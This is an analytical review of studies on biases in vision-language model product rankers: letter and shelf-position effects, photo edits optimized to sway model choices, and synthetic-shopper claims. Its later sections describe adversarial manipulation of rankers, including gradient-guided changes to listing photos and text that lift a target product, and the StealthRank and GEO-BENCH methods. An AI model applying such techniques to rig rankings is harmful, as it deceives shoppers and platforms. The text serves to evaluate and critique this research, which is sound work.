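Answer effects matter much less when one item clearly fits the query. Kim and colleagues replaced the general prompts with specific needs that only one of the twelve products met, such as "something to check whether you have a fever". The hosted models chose that product on 90% to 96% of shelves. Even 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which is 99 times the random-choice odds of 1 to 11, so even GPT-6 Luna's factor of 8.8 for the letter A is small by comparison.

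The large effects in the table therefore come from requests such as "a soft drink", for which every product on the shelf is acceptable. Rerankers often face something in between, because a good retriever returns candidates that all fit the query fairly well. Allouah and colleagues found the same contrast in their agents. The newest models almost never failed when told to buy a particular brand or colour or to stay within a budget. But when one listing was rated 0.1 higher than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials.

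ShelfSight also tests whether models use the prices they can read. When asked which letter belonged to the product at a given price, the hosted models were right on 99% to 100% of shelves. With the ordinary shopping prompt, however, price had no clear effect on their choices. When the prompt described "a shopper on a tight budget", the price elasticity was −2.28 for Qwen3.8-Flash, −2.69 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and −5.64 for GPT-6 Luna. An elasticity of −2.28 means that a 1% higher price reduces choices by about 2.28%. The images were the same under both prompts, so the wording of the request determined whether the models used the prices.

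That is reasonable if a request without a budget implies that price is unimportant. The result is harder to defend for two copies of the same product shown side by side, one at 0.8 times the list price and the other at 1.25 times. When Qwen3.8-Flash chose one of the two as a budget shopper, it took the cheaper copy only 58.7% of the time. Its own elasticity would predict about 75%, and a person on a tight budget would have no reason to choose the more expensive one.

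The choice between photos and text also affects the ranking. Kim and colleagues compared the product effects δ from photo shelves with those from text lists of product names. After correction for noise, the correlations were 0.56 to 0.60 for the three hosted models. A correlation of 0.58 means that the two sets of preferences share only about a third of their variation. By contrast, viewing the same photos from an angle left the preferences almost unchanged, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.03. (The noise correction can push an estimate above one.)

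Kim and colleagues conclude that pack photos carry information that names don't. This is probably right, since the models matched names to photos on 93% to 94% of shelves and so had mostly recognized the products. But with a request as general as "a soft drink", we can't tell whether the photos added relevant evidence, such as bottle size, or just an attractive design. The low correlation shows that the models are sensitive to the photos, which is only one part of using them faithfully.

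### Subtracting letter and position

Once Kim and colleagues have estimated the letter and position effects, they subtract them from the model's answer on a new shelf:

u_j = log p_j − α_j − γ_j

Here p_j is the probability the model assigned to option j, and u_j is the corrected score. Suppose Qwen3.8-Flash assigns 0.30 to a cola labelled A on the top shelf and 0.12 to a ginger ale with a letter of average effect on the bottom shelf. The cola leads by log(0.30/0.12) = 0.92. Subtracting 0.84 for the letter and 0.66 for the shelf leaves −0.58, so the ginger ale ranks first.

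The estimates come from other product categories, so the correction needs no extra queries for the new shelf. The researchers tested it by comparing the corrected ranking with product preferences fitted on other images of the same products. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Model | Answers per shelf | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-VL 0.45B | 1 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
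| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 1 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

The correction helps the two small open models, although their rankings remain poor. The comparison may favour the correction because the same factor model produced the reference preferences, so Kim and colleagues also used a reference made of simple averages. The gains were then smaller, with the two models improving from 0.04 to 0.10 and from 0.08 to 0.20. Qwen3.8-Flash's overall ranking did not improve, but its top product matched the reference on 66% of shelves, up from 58%.

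The gain for Claude Haiku 5.5 is less convincing than it looks. The model gives only a letter, without probabilities, so the ranking before correction is based on how often it chose each product in different images of the shelf. With six answers, counting scored 0.52 and the correction 0.54. With twelve, the correction still scored 0.54, but counting fell to 0.44, although more answers should make a count more reliable. The result also depends on treating products the model never chose as tied. When the researchers instead ranked those products by their estimated letter and position effects, the corrected score at twelve answers was only 0.40.

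These effects need to be estimated separately for real photos. Qwen3.8-Flash gave the first letter 37.3% on real photos where an even choice would give it 9.0%. Subtracting effects measured on the computer-generated shelves lowered this to 24.1%. Subtracting effects measured on other real photos, with the labelled products painted grey, lowered it to 10.0%. The painted photos work better because they hide the products but keep the layout and background of real photos.

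Kim and colleagues also describe how to add back the position effects that people show, which makes sense for predicting what shoppers will buy. But in a search ranking, an advantage for items at the top of the image would be an irrelevant influence, even if it were no larger than the one people show.

### The comparison with real purchases

ShelfSight is part of a project to use VLMs as synthetic shoppers, so that retailers could test a new pack or layout before trying it on customers. The simulator, which Lee (2026) describes in *TwinStore*, builds a digital copy of a store and shows the VLM a map at the entrance and images of the shelves along its route. Kim and colleagues used it to imitate households from a US supermarket panel. They gave each synthetic shopper a description of one household and its purchase rates from weeks 1 to 39. They then compared the shopper's baskets with the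 household's real trips in weeks 40 to 53.

The hit rate is, for each product category in a synthetic basket, the share of the household's real trips that included that category. Synthetic baskets scored 0.291 on average, and replaying one of the household's earlier trips scored 0.288. A list drawn from the household's purchase rates, without a VLM, scored 0.307. The VLM had received suggestions drawn from the same rates, so it could score well by keeping most of them.

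The models added more information of their own when the prompt gave them less to copy. In another test, the only purchase data they received were average rates for the household's age group, with income, children and other details described in words. The differences between demographic groups in the models' output had a correlation of 0.28 with the real differences, compared with 0.16 for the age-group rates alone, 0.13 for a regression trained on 383 households, and 0.52 for replayed real trips. The models evidently contain some information about how groups such as families with children shop.

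Results from other countries were mixed. In Taiwan, customers who lived far from the store bought 1.33 times as many items per trip as those nearby, and the synthetic shoppers bought 1.30 times as many. In Russia, the models reproduced which groups of customers buy alcohol more often (r = 0.56), but for purchases of the store's own brands the correlation was −0.81, so the predicted pattern was nearly the reverse of the real one.

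These results don't show that the models choose products because of what is on the packs. The hit rate counts categories, and it was about the same whether the model received the store as images or as text. A stricter test would be to show people the same ShelfSight shelves and compare their choices with the models' corrected choices.

The authors also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Kim and Baek work for Intellicia, a Korean company that sells consumer research with synthetic respondents. Financial News' *Kakao Ventures Invests in Intellicia, an AI Synthetic-Consumer Technology Startup* (2026) reports that Intellicia raised 3.4 billion won in September 2026 and is preparing to test its store simulator, Parastore, with the operator of the CU convenience stores. The co-author Seungkook Baek appears to be Intellicia's chief executive, Baek Seung-guk. Money Today's *AI Technology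 Responding on Behalf of Consumers* (2026) reports the company's claim that its synthetic consumers reproduce real survey results with over 90% accuracy. The third author, Lee, developed TwinStore as an extension of Parastore.

The conclusion that VLMs are "good synthetic shoppers" suits the company's business, and the abstract omits the plain rate list's higher score and the failed Russian tests, which appear in the appendix. The measured preference for the letter A is easier to trust because it exposes a weakness in the kind of product the company sells. The claim that the effect is easy to remove deserves an independent test.

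### One question about sixteen items, or sixteen questions

The format of the question can change a ranking even when the model and candidates stay the same. Liu and colleagues compared asking a model to choose among all the candidates at once with asking it a separate yes/no question about each one. They used Qwen3.8-27B, which had not been trained for reranking, on a retriever's top 16 candidates in twelve image-search tasks. The retriever's own order had an average hit@1 of 74.85%. The joint choice raised this to 76.76%, while the separate yes/no questions lowered it to 69.50%. The joint choice did better on all twelve tasks.

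On average, for at least seven queries in a hundred, the model put a correct item first in the joint format but not with separate yes/no questions. This resembles the judges that could answer a question about an image but ranked the answers as if they couldn't. A yes/no ranking can therefore underestimate what a model can work out from the pictures. But the joint prompt also lets the model compare candidates and notice a detail that only one of them has. Some of the gain may come from this extra information rather than from knowledge that the yes/no format left unused.

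Liu and colleagues suggest that the yes/no scores have no common scale. They did not test this directly, but two of their results fit the explanation. Further training on text-only decisions, which hardly affected the joint choice here, raised the yes/no result to 71.42%. Qwen3-VL-Reranker-8B, a smaller model trained to rank with yes/no scores, reached 78.36%, so the format can work well if the model has learned to give comparable scores.

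The order of the candidates complicates the comparison. Liu and colleagues always listed them in the retriever's order, so the retriever's top item came first and was labelled A. A model that always answered A would score 74.85%, more than 5 points above the yes/no ranking, without using the pictures. If Qwen3.8-27B prefers A as Qwen3.8-Flash does, that preference would have raised the joint score. It can't explain the joint choice's 1.91-point gain over the retriever, because that gain required the model to replace wrong first items more often than right ones. Repeating the test with the candidates in random order would show how much of the remaining gap reflects better use of the evidence.

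The joint choice improved on the retriever in all nine tasks whose queries contained text. The largest gain, 7.1 points, came in a task that combines a photo with a written change to it. In the three tasks whose query was an image alone, the joint choice lost ground:

| Task with an image-only query | Retriever | Joint choice | Yes/no questions | Qwen3-VL-Reranker-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a caption for an everyday photo | 74.6 | 70.5 | 62.1 | 77.7 |
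| Find a caption for a news photo | 75.9 | 74.2 | 62.7 | 79.6 |
| Find a similar photo | 69.5 | 68.8 | 64.1 | 70.8 |

The trained reranker improved on the retriever in all three tasks, so the candidates contained usable evidence. A text query specifies which features matter, but the model has to infer them from a general instruction when the query is only a photo. This may be why the untrained model does worse, although three tasks are too few to settle the cause. The problem matters in practice for shops because customers who search with a photo often type nothing.

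The benefit of a joint choice also depends on the model. Liu and colleagues tried the same format with five Gemma 4 models, and only the largest, with 31 billion parameters, improved on the retriever's ranking for natural images. The two smallest made the ranking worse on every benchmark.

### Position inside a single item

A retriever can give more weight to some parts of an input than to others, even though it has no option letters or candidate order that could bias it. Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, tested this in CLIP and related retrievers. They divided long captions into six segments, kept one and replaced the others with padding. They moved the remaining segment through all six positions and measured how often the caption still retrieved the right photo.

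Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for longer texts, ranked the right photo first for 58.1% of captions when the opening segment was at the beginning and for 27.8% when it was at the end. In TULIP, which encodes word positions differently, moving the opening segment from first to third place lowered the rate from 66% to 6.5%. The words were the same each time, so their content can't explain the drops.

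Captions usually begin with the most important information, so a model could learn to favour the beginning. Wu and Albreiki tested this explanation by training Long-CLIP on captions with their sentences in random order. The rate then fell from 58.1% to 38.2% when the segment moved to the end, a smaller drop but still a large one. Writing habits therefore explain only part of the bias. In images, the models tended to favour segments at the beginning and end, even though the centre usually contained the most useful information.

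The drops would probably be smaller with complete captions, because text that is mostly padding is unusual input. The tested models also predate VLM-based retrievers such as Qwen3-VL-Embedding. If newer retrievers have a similar bias, a jacket whose description mentions "waterproof" only in the last sentence could rank below an equally waterproof one whose description has it in the first. A shop could check by moving the sentence and seeing whether the jacket's score changes.

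## Effects of changing how an item looks

A seller can replace a product's photo as well as change its position or label. The new photo might show the same backpack on a hiker's shoulder in evening light instead of against a white wall. The light is irrelevant to a shopper who wants a sturdy backpack, so it shouldn't affect the ranking. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) tested how much such edits change VLMs' choices.

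### Choices between edited photos

The researchers collected 100 photos for each of four tasks: recommending a product, a house, a job candidate or a hotel. The products came from 20 popular categories, the houses had similar prices, and the candidates were synthetic people. Google's image-editing model Nano Banana first turned every photo into a square, higher-resolution version, which served as the original. Without this step, a VLM might have preferred edited photos because they were sharper.

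The same editor then produced a simple edit of each photo. For products, the instruction was to make the product more appealing to shoppers but keep it "exactly unchanged". Nine VLMs chose between photos of two different items, such as an edited photo of one backpack and the original photo of another. Each model received every pair in both orders, and the researchers excluded choices that changed with the order, which removes most of the position effect. For products, the researchers asked only which item a shopping agent would recommend, without mentioning a budget or particular need.

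To interpret the choices, Cherep and colleagues assume that each photo has a utility U, a number for how attractive it is to the model. The probability of choosing photo a over photo b is then

P(a over b) = σ(U(a) − U(b))

where σ is the same function as in the reward models' loss. Suppose one backpack's photo leads another's by 0.5, so it wins 62% of the time. If an edit raises the second photo's utility by 1, the second photo leads by 0.5 and now wins 62% of the time. The order of the two backpacks reverses although neither backpack has changed.

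### Improving an edit through feedback

With this model, the researchers can search for the editing instruction that maximizes a photo's utility without changing the item. Their main method, Competitive Visual Prompt Optimization (CVPO), starts with two edited versions of one photo. Gemini 3 Flash compares them in both orders under three judging instructions and generates feedback on what would have made it choose the loser. A language model turns this feedback into several new editing instructions for the losing version, and the editor applies them. The best result replaces the loser for the next round. CVPO stops when the two versions win about equally often, which took 17.4 rounds on average.

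Cherep and colleagues also adapted two existing methods. VisualFeedbackDescent (VFD) keeps the best version so far and replaces it only when a new edit beats it. VisualTextGrad (VTG) revises the instruction in response to written criticism and accepts every revision without comparing the images.

### How far the choices moved

The simple edit raised a photo's chance of selection by about 0.2 to 0.4. CVPO and VFD often added another 0.1 to 0.3, and VTG added less. The table gives the CVPO results, averaged over the four tasks. If the edits made no difference, every figure would be about 0.5.

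| Chooser | Original | Simple edit | After CVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 0.224 | 0.571 | 0.734 |
| GPT-4o | 0.246 | 0.565 | 0.715 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.265 | 0.532 | 0.723 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.273 | 0.533 | 0.706 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.284 | 0.561 | 0.699 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.290 | 0.544 | 0.702 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.304 | 0.564 | 0.679 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.304 | 0.536 | 0.677 |
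| GPT-5.2 | 0.326 | 0.568 | 0.673 |
| People | 0.289 | 0.588 | 0.663 |

The gap between original and optimized photos was 0.51 for Qwen3-VL and 0.35 for GPT-5.2. The edits affected Qwen3-VL and GPT-4o at least as much as Gemini 3 Flash, which had judged the edits during optimization, so they did not merely exploit one model's preferences. GPT-5.2 was less sensitive than the older GPT-4o. All nine models predate the strongest ones of late 2026, which may respond differently.

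### What the edits changed

To identify what the optimization changed, the researchers had a VLM describe the differences between each original and its final version. A language model then grouped the descriptions into themes. The themes were similar across the three methods, and the table lists those for CVPO.

| Task | Recurring changes |
|---|---|
| Products | Furnished rooms or outdoor settings, plants and props, evening light, models and hands, opened products with visible contents |
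| Houses | Sunset skies, lawns and flower beds, pools, fire pits and outdoor kitchens, removal of power lines and cars |
| Job candidates | Suits and glasses, office backgrounds, closer framing, smiles |
| Hotels | Indoor plants, velvet and marble furniture, warm lighting, murals, guests and staff |

A list of changes doesn't show which mattered, so Cherep and colleagues wrote the themes for each task into one editing instruction and applied it in a single step to 20 new photos per task. The resulting images beat the simple edits in three of the four tasks. Products were the exception, perhaps because themes that suit backpacks don't suit beds. With a separate instruction for each product category, the models chose the new versions 59.2% of the time, compared with 55.9% for simple edits. The researchers say this "strongly" supports their explanation, but a difference of that size could be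 due to chance (p ≈ 0.1). Each instruction also combined several themes, so the test can't separate the effects of light, plants and people.

### People moved too

The study included three online experiments with 154 participants in total. In the first, 64 people made 1,920 choices among original, simply edited and optimized photos. They chose originals at a rate of about 0.30 and final optimized versions at 0.62 to 0.68, depending on the optimization method. With CVPO, the gap between the two rates was 0.37 for people, about the same as for the two Claude models and slightly larger than for GPT-5.2.

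The models' figures may overstate their sensitivity compared with people's, because the researchers dropped model choices that changed with the order of the photos but kept every human choice. Suppose a model picks the optimized photo in both orders for 60 pairs, picks the original in both orders for 20, and switches for another 20. Leaving out the switches gives the optimized photos a 75% win rate, while counting each as half a win gives 70%.

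The human results also differed by task. With CVPO, the human rate rose from 0.19 to 0.72 for job candidates but only from 0.38 to 0.60 for products. In the VTG condition, people chose the final product photos slightly less than half the time. People were therefore less sensitive to presentation in shopping, the task closest to item ranking, than they were on average across tasks.

People and models differed most when the final images from the three methods were compared with one another. Every model strongly preferred CVPO's images to VTG's, choosing CVPO's at rates of 0.54 to 0.77 and VTG's at rates of 0.13 to 0.31. Seven of the nine models also preferred CVPO's images to VFD's, while the two Claude models slightly preferred VFD's. Among 50 people, the rates were 0.52 for CVPO, 0.51 for VTG and 0.48 for VFD, with no significant differences. The experiment was too small to detect a slight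 human preference, but it would probably have detected one as strong as the models'. Much of what CVPO added beyond VTG therefore appealed to models but not to people.

These results weaken the idea that edits sway VLMs but not people, at least for the change from an original photo to an edited one. But the edits are still irrelevant to how items should be ranked even if people respond to them too, as is an item's place on the top shelf.

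### Judging whether an image persuades

*Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?* (Park, November 2025) suggests that models respond more strongly than people do to one cue. It compares human and model judgements of whether an image makes a message persuasive, for example an appeal to remove unnecessary electronic devices. The revised version uses 562 image-message pairs on which people largely agreed. GPT-5 identified 99% of the images that people found persuasive, but people found only 51% of the images it called persuasive to be so. Its accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 68.3% for calling every image unpersuasive. GPT-5-mini, Gemma3 and Qwen2.5-VL all scored below 68.3%.

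The first version of the study related these judgements to what the images contained. Showing an object mentioned in the message multiplied the odds of a "persuasive" verdict by 3.3 for human judges and by 2.0 to 2.9 for the four models. Showing a person multiplied the odds by 1.6 to 2.5 for the models and by 1.2 for human judges, though the human result was not statistically significant. The models' result is consistent with the optimized photos, which often gained guests, staff or hands.

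Park had the models label images one at a time. A model that rates all images too highly can still rank them correctly, but giving extra weight to images that contain people could change the order. Part of this weight depends on the prompt. When the prompt described human presence as only one cue whose value depends on context, the models' false-positive rate fell by 9.4 percentage points on average, and the share of persuasive images they identified fell by 4.4 points.

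### Cosmetic change or new evidence

Many of the edits in *Visual Persuasion* were more than cosmetic, although its lay summary calls them "simple cosmetic changes". A pool or an outdoor kitchen makes a house more valuable, and a photo of an open wallet shows how many cards it holds. Some VFD edits changed a product's material or added promotional text. The optimization instructions for hotels explicitly allowed changes to amenities. Cherep and colleagues concede in their discussion of limitations that the boundary between presentation and substance can be fuzzy and that some added amenities may rationally raise the chance of selection.

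This objection matters when judging whether a model uses its knowledge unfaithfully. A model that ranks a house higher because the photo shows a pool is responding to relevant evidence, even if the pool exists only in the edited photo. The shift of 0.2 to 0.4 therefore mixes responses to evidence with responses to presentation.

To check whether the edits preserved each item's identity, the researchers asked people to match originals with their CVPO versions in sets of ten. Two people attempted each pair, and both failed on only 11 of the 400 pairs, ten of which showed job candidates. The items therefore stayed recognizable, but the check doesn't show that they stayed equally good, because a person can recognize a house by its roof and windows even if it has gained a pool.

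A better control would use four versions of each photo: the original, one with only the presentation changed, one with only an amenity added, and one with both changes. Suppose a house wins 50% of its comparisons with the original photo, 62% with a sunset, 73% with a pool and 82% with both. In the utility model, the sunset is worth 0.5, the pool 1.0 and the two together 1.5, so a third of the combined gain comes from presentation. People would first have to confirm that the sunset version doesn't hide or reveal anything relevant. Giving the model the same full list of features with every version would also leave it less reason to infer unseen advantages from an attractive photo.

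Two other studies come closer to changing presentation alone. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) restyled the first listing on each of five web pages for laptops, headphones, hotels and news, without changing its words or pictures. Across four web agents, a coloured background raised the share of clicks on that listing by 11.7 percentage points on average. For GLM-4.1V-9B, one shade of green raised it from 28% to 77%, while a shade of purple cut it to 6%. The share changed less for OpenAI's computer-use agent, rising from 36% to at most 50%. Background colour gives no information about a laptop or a hotel, so these shifts are better evidence of unfaithful use than shifts caused by adding a pool to a photo.

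The effect of size is less clear. Enlarging the listing from 0.8 times its normal size to 1.2 and 1.5 times raised clicks by 12 and 20 points, but this may be partly because larger text is easier for a model to read. Blurring only the item's picture usually made little difference, though Qwen3-VL-8B's clicks fell from 32% to 6% after a slight blur. Blurring the whole listing reduced clicks sharply. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agents rely heavily on text. They compare the agents with people only through earlier studies of human browsing, so they can't say whether a coloured background sways agents or people more.

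Kim and colleagues found a larger effect on their computer-generated shelves. In the commercially hosted models, a yellow frame that added no information about the product multiplied its share of choices by 4.4 to 5.8. An even share of one in twelve would rise to between 37% and 48%. But in their simulated store, a "SPECIAL" sign multiplied purchases by 1.40, close to the factors of 1.37 to 1.54 for displays at two US retailers. A sign can suggest a promotion, which a plain frame does not. The shelf requests were also general, so it is still unclear how much a frame would matter when only one product meets a stated need.

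### Making the photos more alike

Cherep and colleagues tested image normalization as a partial remedy. Before the choice, a model compares the two photos and writes instructions for removing the differences between them without changing the items themselves. After three passes, the gap between the models' choice rates for original and optimized photos was smaller than after one pass or none, but it did not disappear.

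The third human experiment, with 40 participants, tested normalized photos on people. The researchers' regression gives these rates of choosing the optimized photo over an original:

| Task | Before normalization | After three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 72% | 57% |
| Houses | 76% | 57% |
| Job candidates | 83% | 58% |
| Products | 66% | 50% |

For products, the optimized photos lost their advantage. But a result of 50% doesn't prove that people or models now choose based on substance, because two blank images would also produce it.

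With normalization, the models' choices also changed more often when the photos swapped places. The utility model predicts this when two photos become almost equally attractive, because a small position effect can then decide the choice. A near tie is the right outcome if the items differed only in presentation, but if one item was better, normalization may have removed the evidence. This is a real risk because the instructions ask the model to remove "every single difference", including objects and features. Measurements of image similarity showed that normalization moved optimized photos closer to their originals, but it also altered the originals, partly by giving them properties of the optimized photos.

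A test with a known right answer could distinguish the two cases. For the request "a backpack with a side pocket", one photo would show a backpack with the pocket and the other a backpack without it, and either could have the more attractive setting. Good normalization would cancel the effect of the setting and leave the pocket visible, so the model should choose the right backpack whichever photo comes first. A shop could also try a narrower edit that gives every product the same background and lighting but leaves the product's pixels unchanged.

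## Deliberate manipulation of a product ranking

A seller can also change a listing to influence the ranker rather than the shopper. If a VLM responds to details of a photo or description that people overlook, the seller can search for the details that raise the product's rank. *Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization* (Du, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) tested this. A later version of the abstract presents the result as evidence about knowledge grounding, meaning how much the model's ranking depends on what it knows about the items.

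### One altered listing among ten

The researchers collected Amazon listings in ten categories, from baby strollers to yoga mats. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, ten listings from one category, each with a photo, a name and a description, and the model wrote out a ranking from most to least recommended. Each product was the target once, for about 100 targets across the ten categories. The researchers changed only the target's listing and recorded how many places the target moved.

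A program searched for text to add to the target product's description and changes to its photo that would make the model as likely as possible to rank that product first. It had full access to the model's weights, so it could calculate how a small change would affect the output. The added text had to be fluent, and the photo had to stay close to the original. The program changed the text alone, the photo alone, or both together, adapting each to the other. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini wrote an ordinary promotional addition to the description and another OpenAI model edited the photo, both without using the ranking as a guide.

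In the table, a negative change is a rise in the list.

| Change to the listing | Mean rank change | Mean final rank | Share of the possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | −0.73 | 4.77 | 16% |
| Photo only | −1.30 | 4.20 | 29% |
| Text and photo | −2.25 | 3.25 | 50% |
| Ordinary rewriting and photo editing | −0.30 | 5.20 | 7% |

With ten products, the best possible mean change in rank is −4.5. Each product is the target once, so the targets start at ranks 1 to 10, with a mean of 5.5, and moving every target to first place would give a mean change of 1 − 5.5 = −4.5. Du and colleagues call this the expected change "under random promotion", which could be mistaken for the chance level. The chance level is zero, because moving each target to a random place would leave the expected mean rank at 5.5. The joint changes achieved half of the possible rise.

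The study reports no uncertainty for these figures, but a rough estimate can be made. If an edit only scrambled the list, each target would be equally likely to land at any rank from 1 to 10. A random rank has a standard deviation of √((10² − 1)/12) = 2.87, so the mean of 100 such ranks has a standard error of 0.29 and would fall within 0.56 of its expected value 95% of the time. The photo and joint effects are far outside this range, and the text effect is somewhat outside it. The −0.30 for ordinary editing is within it, so it may be noise. Single examples are also weak evidence, because one item's rank can change a lot by chance. In the one example whose full rankings the study prints, a mop with an altered listing rose from ninth to fourth, but a rival with an unchanged listing rose from sixth to first.

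### How visible the changes were

Some of the photo changes were easy to see, although Du and colleagues call the changes imperceptible. They did not ask people to look for them. One product rose from tenth to first, but its photo was so visibly damaged that the researchers count the case as a failure. They also report that some products could rise substantially only with such damage, but do not say how many.

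The effect was larger when the photo could differ more from the original. Stricter limits reduced the mean rise from joint changes from 2.25 places to 1.53, while looser limits increased it to 2.72 but left obvious distortions. Changes that no shopper would notice would therefore probably raise a product by less than 2.25 places on average.

The added text was not always fluent either. One basketball rose from third to first with an altered description that includes the phrase "crafted with for young athletes". A shopper would probably notice the error, though they might take it for a careless translation.

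### Whether text and photo reinforce each other

Du and colleagues conclude that the two modalities "reinforce each other rather than contributing independently", because the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects. That sum is 0.73 + 1.30 = 2.03 places, and the joint effect exceeds it by only 0.22 of a place. The excess is also inconsistent across categories, as the table below shows. The table gives places gained, so a positive number is a rise.

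| Category | Text | Photo | Sum | Both together | Both minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby strollers | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.9 | +2.2 |
| Keyboards | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.7 | +1.5 |
| Juice | 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.4 | +0.9 |
| Non-stick pans | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 | +0.8 |
| Basketballs | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Yoga mats | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Lipsticks | 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | −0.3 |
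| Chips | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| Mops | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| Desk lamps | 2.2 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| Mean | 0.73 | 1.30 | 2.03 | 2.25 | +0.22 |

The joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects in four categories, equals it in two and falls short in four. The differences in the nine categories other than baby strollers add up to zero. If the ten categories are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval for the mean difference is about −0.6 to 1.1 places, so the data are consistent with reinforcement, independence or mild interference.

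For desk lamps, changing the text alone gained 2.2 places, while changing both the text and the photo gained 1.4. The joint search could have matched the 2.2 by leaving the photo unchanged, so it evidently missed a solution that the text search had found. The joint figures therefore depend on how well each search went as well as on how the model combines text and images.

Even if changing the text and photo together gains clearly more places than the two separate changes in total, that would not prove that the modalities interact inside the model, because ranks do not add up the way scores do. Suppose two rivals lead the target by 0.50 and 0.55 points. A text change and a photo change are each worth 0.3 points, so neither alone moves the target past a rival. Together they add exactly 0.6 points, and the target gains two places. Ranks can also hide reinforcement between the two changes, because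 a product that starts second can rise only one place.

A better test would use the probability the model assigns to ranking the target first. The researcher would compare the log-odds of that ranking across four versions of the listing, with the photo and text both altered, only the photo altered, only the text altered, and neither altered. If restoring either the original photo or the original text removed most of the effect, that would be good evidence that the two alterations reinforce each other.

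The results do support the weaker claim that a seller who controls both the text and the photo can manipulate a ranking more effectively than one who controls only the photo. Changing both beat changing the photo alone in all ten categories, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times if the added text made no difference.

### From manipulability to unfaithfulness

The photo results show a violation of the invariance requirement, because the altered photo shows the same product and gives a shopper no better reason to buy it. They are clearer evidence than the text results, since an added sentence can make a relevant new claim, such as that a basketball is lighter than others.

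A ranker that is easy to manipulate can still follow the evidence on nearly every ordinary listing. The program searched for changes to which the model is unusually sensitive, and ordinary photos are unlikely to contain them. A small photo of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. Suppose an imperceptible change to any one of them raises or lowers the item's score by 0.00001. Random changes mostly cancel, and their typical total is 0.00001 × √150,000 = 0.004. If every change is chosen to raise the score, the total is 0.00001 × 150,000 = 1.5. In the earlier example, the red jacket led the other by 1 point because its photo matched the query. Chosen changes to the other jacket's photo would reverse that lead, while random ones would barely affect it. Real models are more complicated than this calculation.

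Resistance to such changes would not prove faithful use either, since a ranker that sorted products by price would not be affected by them. The photo effect of 1.30 places shows that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's ranking depends on the image, though not necessarily on its relevant parts.

It is also unclear whether the altered photos made the model misread the products, for example by mistaking a cheap stroller for a sturdier one, or whether the model recognized their features and ranked them higher anyway. Du and colleagues did not ask the model about those features before and after the change.

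### What changed in the revised abstract

In the January 2026 abstract of *Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization*, Du and colleagues describe a security weakness in product search. They state that manipulation can compromise rankings "without triggering conventional content filters", although their experiments include no such filter. The revised abstract drops that statement and instead discusses how reliably VLMs use their cross-modal knowledge. The new framing suits KnowFM, the workshop that published the paper in July 2026, since ACL's call for papers is about what models know and how they use it.

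The new abstract names no further models and gives no new figures, but it makes the stronger claim that good content is not enough to raise a product and that "direct alignment with the model's internal knowledge utilization mechanism is required". The January experiments can't support this. The search adjusted the listing according to the model's output and did not examine how the model stores or uses knowledge. The evidence about content quality comes from one comparison, in which two commercial models each made an edit without feedback from the ranker. In Cherep and colleagues' experiments, visible edits refined through feedback clearly swayed the VLMs, though the VLMs were choosing between two photos.

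The result also comes from tests on only one model. Du and colleagues write that a real seller would not have access to the platform's ranker and would have to prepare the changes on a similar open model, but they did not test whether changes prepared on one model work on another. They also did not try the changes on a live shop, where the platform may resize or compress photos and combine the VLM's ranking with sales data.

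### Manipulation of text-only rankers

Research on rankers that read only text is further along, and it gives reasons to be careful with results from a single setup. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, compared 15 ways of changing a product's or document's description in May 2026. They used 729 targets in 83 lists and four language models as rankers. Every list appeared in ten random orders, and the researchers took the target's median rank. They measured the normalized gain,

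(rank before − rank after) / (number of items − 1)

which is 1 when an item moves from last place to first. Multiplying by 9 gives the places gained in a list of ten. The table shows four of the methods on the main ranker, Llama-3.1-8B.

| Change to the description | Mean normalized gain | Places in a list of ten | Targets moved to first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts with feedback from the ranker | 0.179 | 1.6 | 24% |
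| One general rewrite, no access to the ranker | 0.125 | 1.1 | 22% |
| One persuasive addition, no access to the ranker | 0.053 | 0.5 | 7% |
| StealthRank, with access to the ranker's weights | 0.031 | 0.3 | 10% |

StealthRank, which Du and colleagues adapted for the text side of their study, did worse here than a single rewrite by GPT-4o-mini, which had no information about the ranker. At least for text-only rankers, then, better-written content can be enough to move a product up, without access to the model's internals. The ordinary editing in Du and colleagues' study may have done poorly partly because GPT-4o-mini only added text to the description. In Nimase and colleagues' test, a one-off addition by the same model gained 0.042, or 0.4 places, close to the 0.30 that Du and colleagues found.

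StealthRank probably scored low because its program had the weights but not the exact prompt that the ranker would later receive. To see how much such details matter, Nimase and colleagues scored texts already produced by StealthRank's released program in two ways. The mean gain was 0.25 with StealthRank's own evaluation script and 0.05 with the shared prompt and shuffled lists. On one dataset it fell from 0.43 to 0.03. The two evaluations differed in prompt format, wording and product order, and the researchers did not test these separately. Rivalry is unlikely to explain the lower figure, because two of the benchmark's four authors, Yue Zhao and Xiyang Hu, also worked on StealthRank and on Du and colleagues' study.

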